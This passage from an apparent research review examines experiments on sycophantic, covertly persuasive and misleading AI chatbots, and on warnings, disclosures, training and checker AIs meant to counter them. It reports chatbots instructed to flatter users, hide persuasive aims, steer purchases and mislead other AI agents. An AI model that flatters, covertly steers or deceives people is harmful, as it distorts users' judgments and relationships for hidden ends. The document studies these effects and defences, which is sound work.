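In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and moral, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and immoral. The differences between the two groups could therefore come from the flattery, the condemnation or both. The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot because, in their experience, people often took neutral replies as support. Nobody knew who had been at fault in these conflicts, so some participants may have been correct to think they were in the right.

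In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had used the neutral one. The outcomes measured differ from those in the *Science* paper, but the result suggests that criticism produced much of the effects in the table.

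Participants described the supportive and the critical chatbot as objective about equally often, even though the researchers had fixed both verdicts before the conversation began. In the second experiment, people who considered the chatbot more objective were also more influenced by its support. They may have been more receptive because they thought it was neutral, or they may have called it objective because they accepted its verdict.

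Believing that a person had written the reply made participants trust it more and rate its quality higher, but did not significantly affect how much it changed their view of the conflict. Trust and influence also did not change together in the donation experiment.

### One-sided facts and pleasant words

Flattery also affects political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), participants discussed gun control with an ordinary chatbot, one that validated their opinion or one that questioned it. A control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

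Short conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. People who talked to a flattering chatbot also rated themselves further above average on qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

Participants saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side. They seem to have judged bias by whether the chatbot disagreed with them, and people who do this will be most suspicious of the chatbot that could correct them. Participants in the *Science* paper did not see the critical chatbot as highly biased, perhaps because people expect slanted arguments about gun control more than about a quarrel with a friend.

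In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated facts from validation by having some chatbots give facts for one side and others simply validate or disagree. The one-sided facts caused most of the change in opinions, while the validation caused most of the enjoyment. A user who watches for compliments is therefore watching for the part that changes opinions less. Similarly, in the bookshop experiment, the chatbot's treatment of rival books predicted people's choices better than its praise did.

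### How selected evidence misleads a careful reasoner

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that these results don't require vanity or wishful thinking. The user in its model applies Bayes' rule perfectly but doesn't realise that the chatbot chooses evidence to fit the user's guess.

For example, suppose a user thinks there is a 60% chance that a supplement helps people sleep. She tells a chatbot that she thinks it works and asks for reports from people who have tried it. If the supplement works, 80% of all reports are favourable, and if it doesn't, 20% are. Each favourable report multiplies the odds that it works by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each unfavourable one divides them by 4. After f favourable and u unfavourable reports, the odds are

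(0.6 / 0.4) × 4^(f − u).

Suppose the supplement does not work, but the user starts out 60% sure that it does. An impartial chatbot picks reports at random, so five of them will typically include one favourable and four unfavourable. Her odds fall from 1.5 to 1.5/64, and her belief falls to 2%. A flattering chatbot picks reports as if her guess were true, so she typically sees four favourable and one unfavourable. Even if every report it shows her is genuine, her odds rise to 1.5 × 64 = 96, and she becomes 99% sure that the supplement works.

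The flattering chatbot does just as much for people who guess the opposite. Imagine a hundred users who all start at 60%. In the model, people state a guess in proportion to their belief in it, so sixty say that the supplement works and forty say that it doesn't. If each user hears one report, 48 of the first group and 8 of the second will hear a favourable one, or 56 in total. A favourable report raises a user's belief to 6/7 and an unfavourable one lowers it to 3/11, so the average belief is

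0.56 × 6/7 + 0.44 × 3/11 = 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60,

exactly where it began. As the reports accumulate, the sixty grow nearly certain that the supplement works and the forty nearly certain that it doesn't. The group as a whole has learned nothing.

A user who knew how the chatbot chose its reports would stay at 60%, because she would hear the same mix of reports whether or not the supplement worked. She could also ask for reports without saying what she thought, so the chatbot would have no guess to match.

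In the model the user's guess stays the same, but in a real conversation it may become more extreme. *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, from the United Nations University, describes a related model in which the chatbot's approval leads the user to propose a more extreme version of the idea, which the chatbot also approves. Even a perfectly rational user can end up in this spiral.

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule, which was that all three numbers were even. They told a chatbot their guess and how confident they were, saw another set of numbers that fitted the rule, and guessed again, for three rounds in all. Someone who guesses "increases by two" learns little from 8, 10, 12, but 2, 8, 14 shows that the guess is wrong.

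| How the chatbot chose its numbers | Found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on choosing numbers | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot in the last row had much the same effect as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. With random numbers, participants found the rule five times as often, and most of the others at least learned that their guess was doubtful.

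The ordinary chatbot may have confirmed guesses because it treated a stated guess as a request for another example, rather than to flatter the user. A fifth chatbot had instructions to make people feel intelligent and correct, and 11.8% of its users found the rule, at least as large a share as with the ordinary chatbot. Praise alone therefore does not seem to have been the obstacle. The puzzle was also abstract, and participants had little reason to care about their first guess.

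### Three weeks of personal advice

Friends and family can correct a flattering chatbot's advice if people still consult them. Ibrahim and colleagues studied this in their main experiment by randomly assigning 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it over three weeks, on topics chosen because uncritical support might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

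People normally preferred to take personal problems to those close to them rather than to the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among users of the flattering chatbot than among users of the neutral one. Users of the flattering chatbot also felt increasingly understood by it, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. Their satisfaction with their real social life averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

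These differences are small, and people with the flattering chatbot spent as much time with others as those with the neutral one. They were no more certain of their views and no less humble about what they knew. They also did not rate themselves significantly further above the average person, whereas Rathje and colleagues found inflated self-ratings. Three weeks of flattery seems to have changed whom people wanted to ask more than what they thought of themselves. The experiment was too short to show whether this change would last. If it did, people might hear fewer objections from those who know them.

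### When a flattering assistant still improves decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann tested ordinary flattery on a much wider range of decisions. They gave each of 1,510 Americans ten tasks from a set of thirty, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments and estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made their decision either alone, after a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to a chatbot instructed to make them confident in their leaning.

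The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made answers slightly more accurate in tasks with a correct solution. With the more flattering chatbot, 77% of considerations supported the user's leaning, and the two groups ended up about as far apart as they would have without any chatbot. Flattery therefore influenced people, but at the ordinary level the useful information had more effect.

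Most researchers did not see this coming. Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

This is consistent with the supplement example if the user had already read the four favourable reports before she arrived at 60%. Seeing them again should not change her belief, but the one unfavourable report should lower it to 27%. People usually know the arguments for their own side, so the minority of opposing points in an ordinary chatbot's answer may be the only part that is new to them. A chatbot does more damage if it finds new support for the user's opinion or leaves out the other side altogether.

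Many of the tasks were also unlike the situations that worry critics of sycophancy. Forecasting a company's earnings, for example, has little bearing on most people's self-respect, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm on matters closer to a person's identity. But they note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models even on divisive political issues. The effects appeared with chatbots instructed to flatter or to disagree.

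### Recognising flattery and valuing it

Some users recognise flattery. Participants in the donation experiment rated ChatGPT as more sycophantic than human advisors. Dan Jurafsky, a co-author of the *Science* paper, told Stanford University that users know models flatter them but don't know that the flattery makes users more self-centred. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people may learn to discount an AI's compliments, as employers discount top marks from a university that gives them to everyone.

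There is little sign yet that users guard effectively against flattery from AI. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who named flattery as a drawback of AI responded to the chatbot's advice much as everyone else did. Labels warning of sycophancy reduced people's trust in a chatbot without reliably reducing its influence, and insincere compliments from a shop leave an impression even on customers who recognize them as insincere. Flattery also poses a problem that sponsored recommendations do not. Users may know that chatbots tend to agree with them, but the agreement sounds the same whether they are right or wrong.

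Validation is not always a fault. People in Ibrahim and colleagues' research said they wanted understanding and recognition when they discussed a problem with someone close to them, and the flattering chatbot provided more of both than the neutral one. Someone losing their nerve about a sound decision may need encouragement more than further objections. Batista and Griffiths add that following the user's ideas is often the right behaviour in creative work. A novelist who wants help with a plot has no hidden fact to discover, but someone who asks whether to apologise to a friend may be relying on the chatbot to notice what they have missed.

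## Experiments on whether people check AI advice

Checking advice can protect a user who never suspects a motive. For example, a traveller who compares prices will see that the recommended flight costs twice as much as another. Knowing about commissions may not stop a traveller from booking that flight if they don't compare prices. Researchers have mostly studied checking with AI systems that were wrong but had no sponsor. In these experiments, people often accepted wrong advice, though they rejected advice that came with absurd reasons. Several attempts to make people more careful also made them reject good advice.

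### Failing to check and failing to suspect

Automation bias can lead users to accept steered advice even when they have no opinion about the assistant's motives. The early research looked at automated aids that served no sponsor and whose makers wanted them to be right. A pilot or doctor who had come to trust such an aid might follow it even when the instruments or the patient's condition contradicted it. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made this mistake less often when they were accountable for being accurate.

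The distinction matters for the experiments in which chatbots secretly steered people. Someone who accepted the bookshop chatbot's recommendation may have believed the chatbot was neutral, or may not have considered whether it was. Learning who pays for the advice could correct the mistaken belief, but it may do little for someone who wasn't going to check the advice anyway.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

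*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also get an answer from an AI. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about, so that a language model would tend to make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

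In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. When the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers from the same model, the rates were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments added financial incentives for some participants, who earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

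| Version of the experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule explained once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Reminder at every question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

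Without money at stake, people with AI were right 9.2% of the time across these experiments, compared with 27.5% for people without it. They answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have got questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right. They were also more confident, at 75.9 on a 100-point scale compared with 29.6.

People were more careful when money was at stake. In the version with reminders, they consulted the AI on an average of 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27. They also overrode its advice more often when the advice appeared automatically. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI, which cost them money. With reminders, people with AI answered 16% of the questions correctly and 76% wrongly, losing an average of about 36 cents over the six questions. People without AI lost about 3 cents, and anyone who declined every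 question would have lost nothing.

The AI's advice was nearly always wrong, so Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following it cannot have been sensible delegation. But the participants didn't know the advice was so unreliable. Stronger models, such as GPT-5.5, often answered most of these questions correctly, so people used to such models had some reason to expect a right answer. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. The researchers also didn't record whether participants looked anything up, so they measured how often people accepted the advice, not how often they checked it.

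The results are still relevant to steering because a sponsored assistant can look just like the reliable one people are used to. Shoppers who admit they don't know which mattress is better have a reason to read reviews or visit a shop. An assistant's ready answer may remove that reason, whether the answer is a mistake or an advertisement.

### Judging an advisor by what AI can usually do

People can also rely on an AI because of what they expect from AI in general. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested this with transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show from the 1950s. Three contestants claimed to be the same person, and two were lying to try to win money. The 545 participants read five transcripts, guessed who was telling the truth in each, and then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. A correct final guess could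 earn them $3.

The researchers selected from GPT-4's guesses to create advisors that were right about one, two or three of the five transcripts. They told half the participants how accurate their advisor was.

| Advisor's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in correct answers, hidden | Change in correct answers, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | about 0 |
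| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

When participants didn't know their advisor's accuracy, they switched to the worst advisor's answers almost as often as to the best advisor's. Whichever advisor they had, they typically expected it to be right on three transcripts in five. That was correct for the best advisor, so learning its accuracy made little difference. Among participants who had the worst advisor and didn't know its accuracy, first guesses were more accurate than final answers.

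Disclosing the advisor's accuracy stopped this loss, but people still didn't make full use of the information. With three contestants, an advisor that is right 20% of the time does worse than random guessing, so its choice is evidence against the contestant it names. Each of the other two has a 40% chance of being the right one. Yet participants who knew the advisor's accuracy switched to its choice on 14% of the transcripts.

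The AI gave no reasons, so participants could check its guess only against the transcript. The experiment also concerned the AI's competence rather than its motives. But a sponsored assistant could exploit the same habit if people expect it to be as helpful as other assistants they have used.

### Absurd reasons and good ones

People check the content of AI advice to some extent. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 663 people in the United Kingdom an everyday dilemma before and after a conversation with an AI advisor. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200, then finds they could get $300 online. The AI always recommended the selfish option, in this case taking the $300.

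Some participants read good reasons for this, such as the usefulness of an extra $100. Others read a recommendation that merely restated the dilemma. A third group read absurd reasons, including that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply.

The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points toward the selfish option on a 100-point scale. Adding good reasons did not make it significantly more persuasive. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points in the opposite direction, although the researchers had not predicted this reversal.

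Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow an AI's recommendation if it seems good enough, without giving much weight to the reasons. The good reasons may also have told people nothing new, since anyone who read the dilemma already knew about the extra $100. In Jones and colleagues' experiments on science and logic, where an argument can contain something the listener hasn't thought of, an AI that argued for a wrong answer persuaded far more people than a one-line recommendation did.

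People also pay some attention to reasons when they choose an advisor. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people chose between three AI advisors for everyday dilemmas. The most popular advisor, which received 40% of choices, appealed to values the participant held but recommended the option those values did not favour.

In another experiment by Landes and colleagues, an AI first gave some of the 490 participants ridiculous advice on other problems. It told one who had lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated this AI much lower than one that had given sensible advice. But when both AIs later gave the same moral advice, they were about equally persuasive.

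These participants seem to have judged each answer separately. People who check this way notice absurd claims, such as that a laptop is sentient, but would miss a sponsored recommendation with plausible reasons. They would also be no more careful with an assistant's next answer after catching it steering them. People might distrust an assistant for longer over a hidden commission than over a silly answer, but this experiment did not test that.

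*Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues, 2026) examined whether some people check content better than others. In the study, 99 Polish students each read one of three AI-written conversations about exercise and mental health. On a seven-point scale, students rated the credibility of the accurate conversation at 5.3 and of the two pseudoscientific ones at 3.7 and 3.4.

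Students who more readily admitted that their health beliefs might be wrong found the pseudoscience less credible, with correlations of −.39 and −.46. For the accurate conversation, there was almost no correlation. But only 33 students read each conversation, and the difference between the correlations for the accurate and the most extreme versions could be due to chance. A combined analysis did find a difference, which Rządeczka and colleagues call "suggestive rather than conclusive". The study can't show that humility causes people to check more carefully, and none of the conversations had a sponsor whose motives students might suspect.

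### Making people answer first

Making people think before they see AI advice can encourage them to check it. Designers borrowed the idea from medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or pause before settling on a diagnosis. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that held back an AI's recommendation or required people to give their own answer first. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) says these designs reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations of the recommendation did. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that stricter designs improved people's decisions but made the systems less pleasant to use.

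Explanations can make wrong AI advice more convincing. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while showing sources helped people reject the incorrect ones. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 731 people in which explanations helped only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem alone. This may be why asking a shopping assistant for a table helps, since a table makes the options easier to compare.

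Later results for designs that make people think first have been mixed. Three such designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research in which such designs increased automation bias, and warns of "alert fatigue" among doctors who see too many prompts.

The participants in the lie-detection experiment had also answered first, and those who unknowingly had the worst advisor still lost accuracy by switching to its answers. A first answer gives people something to compare with the AI's, but they may abandon it if they think the AI knows better. Someone buying a first mattress has no answer to give, but they could write down a price limit and the features they need before asking, which would at least make it easier to notice a recommendation that doesn't fit.

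### Teaching people about AI's mistakes

Lessons about AI might help people check its advice without a special design. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, cite a study in which doctors unfamiliar with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose the treatment an AI recommended than doctors who were very familiar with it. To test whether a short lesson would reduce such reliance, they gave some Estonian high-school students a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it well, and gave others only a brief general introduction. The 36 students then worked on eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong on four of them.

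| | Read the lesson | Read the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Accepted correct advice | 63.2% | 80.9% |
| Difference | 14.5 points | 25.0 points |

The fall in acceptance of wrong advice could be due to chance, but the fall in acceptance of correct advice was larger and statistically significant. If anything, students who read the lesson were worse at telling good advice from bad. Students who took longer to decide also tended to reject more of both kinds of advice. The lesson took only about four minutes to read, and the experiment had so few students that it could easily have missed a useful effect.

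A longer and more practical lesson had better results. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15. Some attended a two-hour workshop where they practised judging a chatbot's answers and asking again when an answer wasn't good enough. Two days later, both groups used a chatbot to solve science problems. When pupils had accepted a poorly worded question suggested by the researchers, those from the workshop asked a follow-up 59.2% of the time and the others 27.9%. The workshop pupils also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got slightly higher marks.

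The researchers assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The workshop also did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources or to recognise flattery. Asking follow-up questions helps when an answer is incomplete, but a sponsored assistant can answer them with more reasons to buy the sponsor's product.

Telling people to be suspicious seems less useful. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau gave people AI advice on classifying images and made the advice less accurate as the experiment went on. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* reports that urging participants to distrust it did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

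Some users already trust AI too little. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) examined students' conversations with ChatGPT about quiz problems. Students got the answer wrong in 46 cases because they ignored a correct suggestion, and in 14 cases because they relied on ChatGPT when they shouldn't have. More suspicion would probably have lowered these students' scores.

### A second AI that watches the first

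Software could do some of the checking instead. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a browser tool in which a second AI checks a chatbot's replies for five patterns of manipulation, including flattery and favouritism toward a brand. When it detects one, an animated dog warns the user. The researchers tested the tool on 150 people who planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot designed to use these patterns.

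Without the tool, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings at the moment of manipulation lowered this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to each warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not reliably different from either figure. Teaching people about the patterns beforehand did not reliably help. Each group had only about 30 people, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

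Across the whole experiment, 80% of participants never reported any manipulation, and those who got the helpful warnings did not report significantly more of it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that people can resist steering without recognising it, but people may also have seen no need to report something the dog had just pointed out. Participants reported flattery only 4% of the time and followed 77% of the recommendations that came with it.

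A checker needs to be vigilant itself. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same kinds of stories about credit cards, houses and prescriptions that Oktar and colleagues had given people. They compared each model's judgments with those of a Bayesian listener using the model's own ratings of the speaker's trustworthiness and incentive. GPT-4o had the highest correlation of the ten models, at .91.

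The results were much worse for 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, where the correlation was below .2 for all three models tested. Prompting the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation, but only to .31 at most. The models did better with short messages, possibly because the extra material in long ones distracted them. Their answers may also have reflected how knowledgeable the speaker seemed, which the Bayesian model leaves out. These models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

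*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models had to find a safe download among malicious websites, pick the best deal among online listings that included a scam, and choose a code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model advised them, either honestly or with instructions to mislead.

Misleading advice lowered the models' success rate by 40.6 percentage points on average. Yet when asked to rate each recommended action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), the models gave misleading advice an average of −0.47 and honest advice 0.54. They could tell good advice from bad but often didn't unless asked, much like people who have persuasion knowledge but don't use it.

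Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a sentence warning the model that the advice might be manipulative. In the second, the model chose an action without seeing the advice and separately rated the recommended action without seeing the advisor's arguments. Without any advice, the models succeeded about 71% of the time, a rate calculated from the paper's averages.

| | Misleading advice | Honest advice |
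|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Separate ratings | 67% | 74% |

The separate ratings protected the models well, but largely by making them ignore the advisor. The procedure keeps an estimate of the advisor's helpfulness, λ, which starts at 0.5. After one piece of advice that the model rates at v, where v is positive, the estimate becomes

λ = 0.5 + v²/4.

When the advice differs from the model's own choice, the model follows it only if λ is higher than the model's usual success rate without help. For a model that succeeds 70% of the time, this requires v to be above about 0.89. Honest advice with the average rating of 0.54 raises λ only to 0.57, so the model would reject it in a single decision. An advisor can earn more trust over several steps, but two of the three tasks had only one step.

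These experiments tested models making their own decisions rather than checking advice for a person. A user could still use the same method by asking a second assistant about a product without repeating the first assistant's arguments for it.

### Who owns the checker

The second assistant's owner may also have a commercial interest in what it flags. A browser company that sells advertising would have a reason to overlook its advertisers' attempts to steer users, while a company that sells protection against manipulation would gain from frequent alarms. If one company supplies both assistants, the same commercial interest could affect both.

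Poonsiriwong and colleagues built their tool on a model that anyone can download. Outsiders can test such a model, and users might eventually run it on their own computers, which would make them less dependent on the company behind the assistant. But someone still has to decide what the checker counts as manipulation. Even checkers without a conflict of interest may disagree, as Maier and colleagues' three judges did about undisclosed sponsorship.

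## Experiments on labels, warnings and disclosures of motive

A legal requirement to show a notice can reach everyone who uses an assistant, whereas a second AI protects only the people who install it. Notices differ in what users learn from them. An *identity disclosure* states only that the user is dealing with an AI or AI-generated content. A *sponsor label* marks an item as paid for. A *motive disclosure* explains what the AI is trying to achieve, for whom, or how. Most current rules call for identity disclosures and sponsor labels, but the largest reduction in a chatbot's influence so far came from a motive disclosure.

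### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) contrasts this rule with the EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising. Political advertisers must label their ads as political and name the sponsor. If they use personal data to choose who sees an ad, they must also explain the main criteria. That regulation does not cover chatbots, so a campaign could meet Article 50's requirement without telling users that its chatbot is trying to change their minds.

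The United States has no equivalent federal law on AI labels. Two bills introduced in Congress in 2023 would have required them, but neither passed, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*. On advertising, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, stated in 2015 that an ad is deceptive if consumers cannot identify it as an ad and are misled into thinking it is independent or impartial. Xu and colleagues conclude that AI companies must mark any ads they insert into answers. The mark need not explain how the assistant will promote the ad.

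Some American lawmakers are also considering warnings about how chatbots behave, especially toward minors. Ibrahim and colleagues cite legislation on companion chatbots in California and New York, and object that these proposals assume warnings help people resist an AI's influence.

### An AI label compared with a motive disclosure

In the week before Article 50 took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults each talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, argued for the policy with facts and evidence. It had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them.

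One group saw no notice. A second saw a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge, and a banner during the chat reminded them that they were talking to an AI. The third group's card had the same badge, followed by a warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. The warning named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted part of its instructions, listed the kinds of evidence it would use, and disclosed that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim. People had to stay on the card's page for at least ten seconds.

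| | No notice | Identity disclosure | Identity and motive disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift toward the policy (100-point scale) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Knew they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Persuasion knowledge (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 4.49 | 5.20 |
| Argued against the chatbot in their heads (1 to 7) | 3.45 | 3.60 | 4.09 |
| Explicitly disagreed during the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

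The ratings on seven-point scales are estimates for someone who started out neutral about the policy.

The identity disclosure made almost no difference. After adjusting for people's opinions before the chat, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated its effect at 0.06 points, and their data rule out an effect larger than about 2 points in either direction. The motive disclosure cut the shift roughly in half, with an estimated reduction for all 60 policies.

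People who saw the motive disclosure were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them, and they looked harder for flaws in the chatbot's arguments. They did not become noticeably angrier or leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice. This fits Friestad and Wright's theory of how people use persuasion knowledge. But the researchers asked about awareness and counterarguments only after measuring opinions, so they cannot prove that either one caused the smaller shift in opinions.

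The motive disclosure told people what the chatbot aimed to do, how it would do it and that it would hide its aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test these separately, so people may have responded to any of them. A campaign required to disclose only its aim might therefore see a smaller drop in influence.

The remaining 6.3-point shift is not necessarily a failure of vigilance. A listener who knows that an advocate picks favourable facts should wonder what the advocate left out, but can still learn from the facts presented. Judging whether halving the effect was too little discounting or too much would require knowing how strong the case for each policy really was.

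### Why an AI label often makes no difference

The simplest explanation for why the identity disclosure failed is that people already knew they were talking to an AI. Nearly 30% of those who had seen no notice falsely recalled seeing an AI label. Of those who had seen only the identity disclosure, 97.8% recalled it, so people had not overlooked it.

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a little-discussed policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The AI label did not make the message less persuasive, even though most participants believed it. Of those who saw the label,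 94.6% thought an AI had written the message, compared with 31% of those who saw no label.

The label therefore gave many people new information, but it did not change how much the message persuaded them. On average, the messages moved support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The estimated difference in persuasion between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way. The AI-labelled message was about 1 point less persuasive than the one credited to a human expert, a difference that could be due to chance. Older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

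The label's wording may have hidden an effect. Gallegos and colleagues told people that the AI was an expert trained in American policy, which could have offset any distrust of machines. They had also corrected factual errors in the messages. A plain AI label might have a larger effect on a message whose errors were left in.

The supposed identity of the speaker can matter very little in conversation, too. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o, which used evidence to argue against it. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others only that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two labels.

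Some participants who were told they had a human expert doubted it. In comments afterwards, 45% of this group clearly described a human, and 21% suspected an AI. The result was the same when Boissin and colleagues excluded those who had suspected an AI, though this comparison is weaker because people formed their suspicions during the experiment.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) had 554 participants. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, the chatbot reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more among people who thought it was human. In work by Ji and Zhang, also described in the review, an "AI-written" label made health messages less persuasive, although strong arguments made up for part of the loss. The effect of an AI label thus varies between studies, and it seems to be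 small when the arguments are good.

AI labels have a clearer effect on images. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on social media posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations and made people somewhat less willing to share the posts. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, also found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that.

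The difference between images and arguments makes sense. A picture that looks like a photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera took it, so learning that an AI made it removes most of its value as evidence. But an argument for importing cheaper medicines is just as good or bad whoever wrote it. The word "AI" doesn't reveal who stands to gain in either case, which is what someone using a sponsored assistant needs to know.

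### Warnings about flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues tested a notice describing what a chatbot tends to do. Each of their 2,610 participants discussed a conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner above the chat, and a second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third read that the chatbot was an AI that "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth group read the same warning, plus a statement that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

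The table shows how each banner changed people's ratings compared with no banner, in standard deviations.

| | AI only | Flattery warning | Flattery and harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | less than 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Chatbot seemed objective | less than 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likely to use it again | less than 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
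| Felt they were in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Both flattery warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective. None of the banners had a statistically significant effect on whether people felt they were in the right or wanted to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of the chatbot without making them less susceptible to it, and so might give a false sense of protection. They report that Marvel and Ju (2026), in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, similarly found that, in politics, warning labels did not stop flattering chatbots from making people overconfident.

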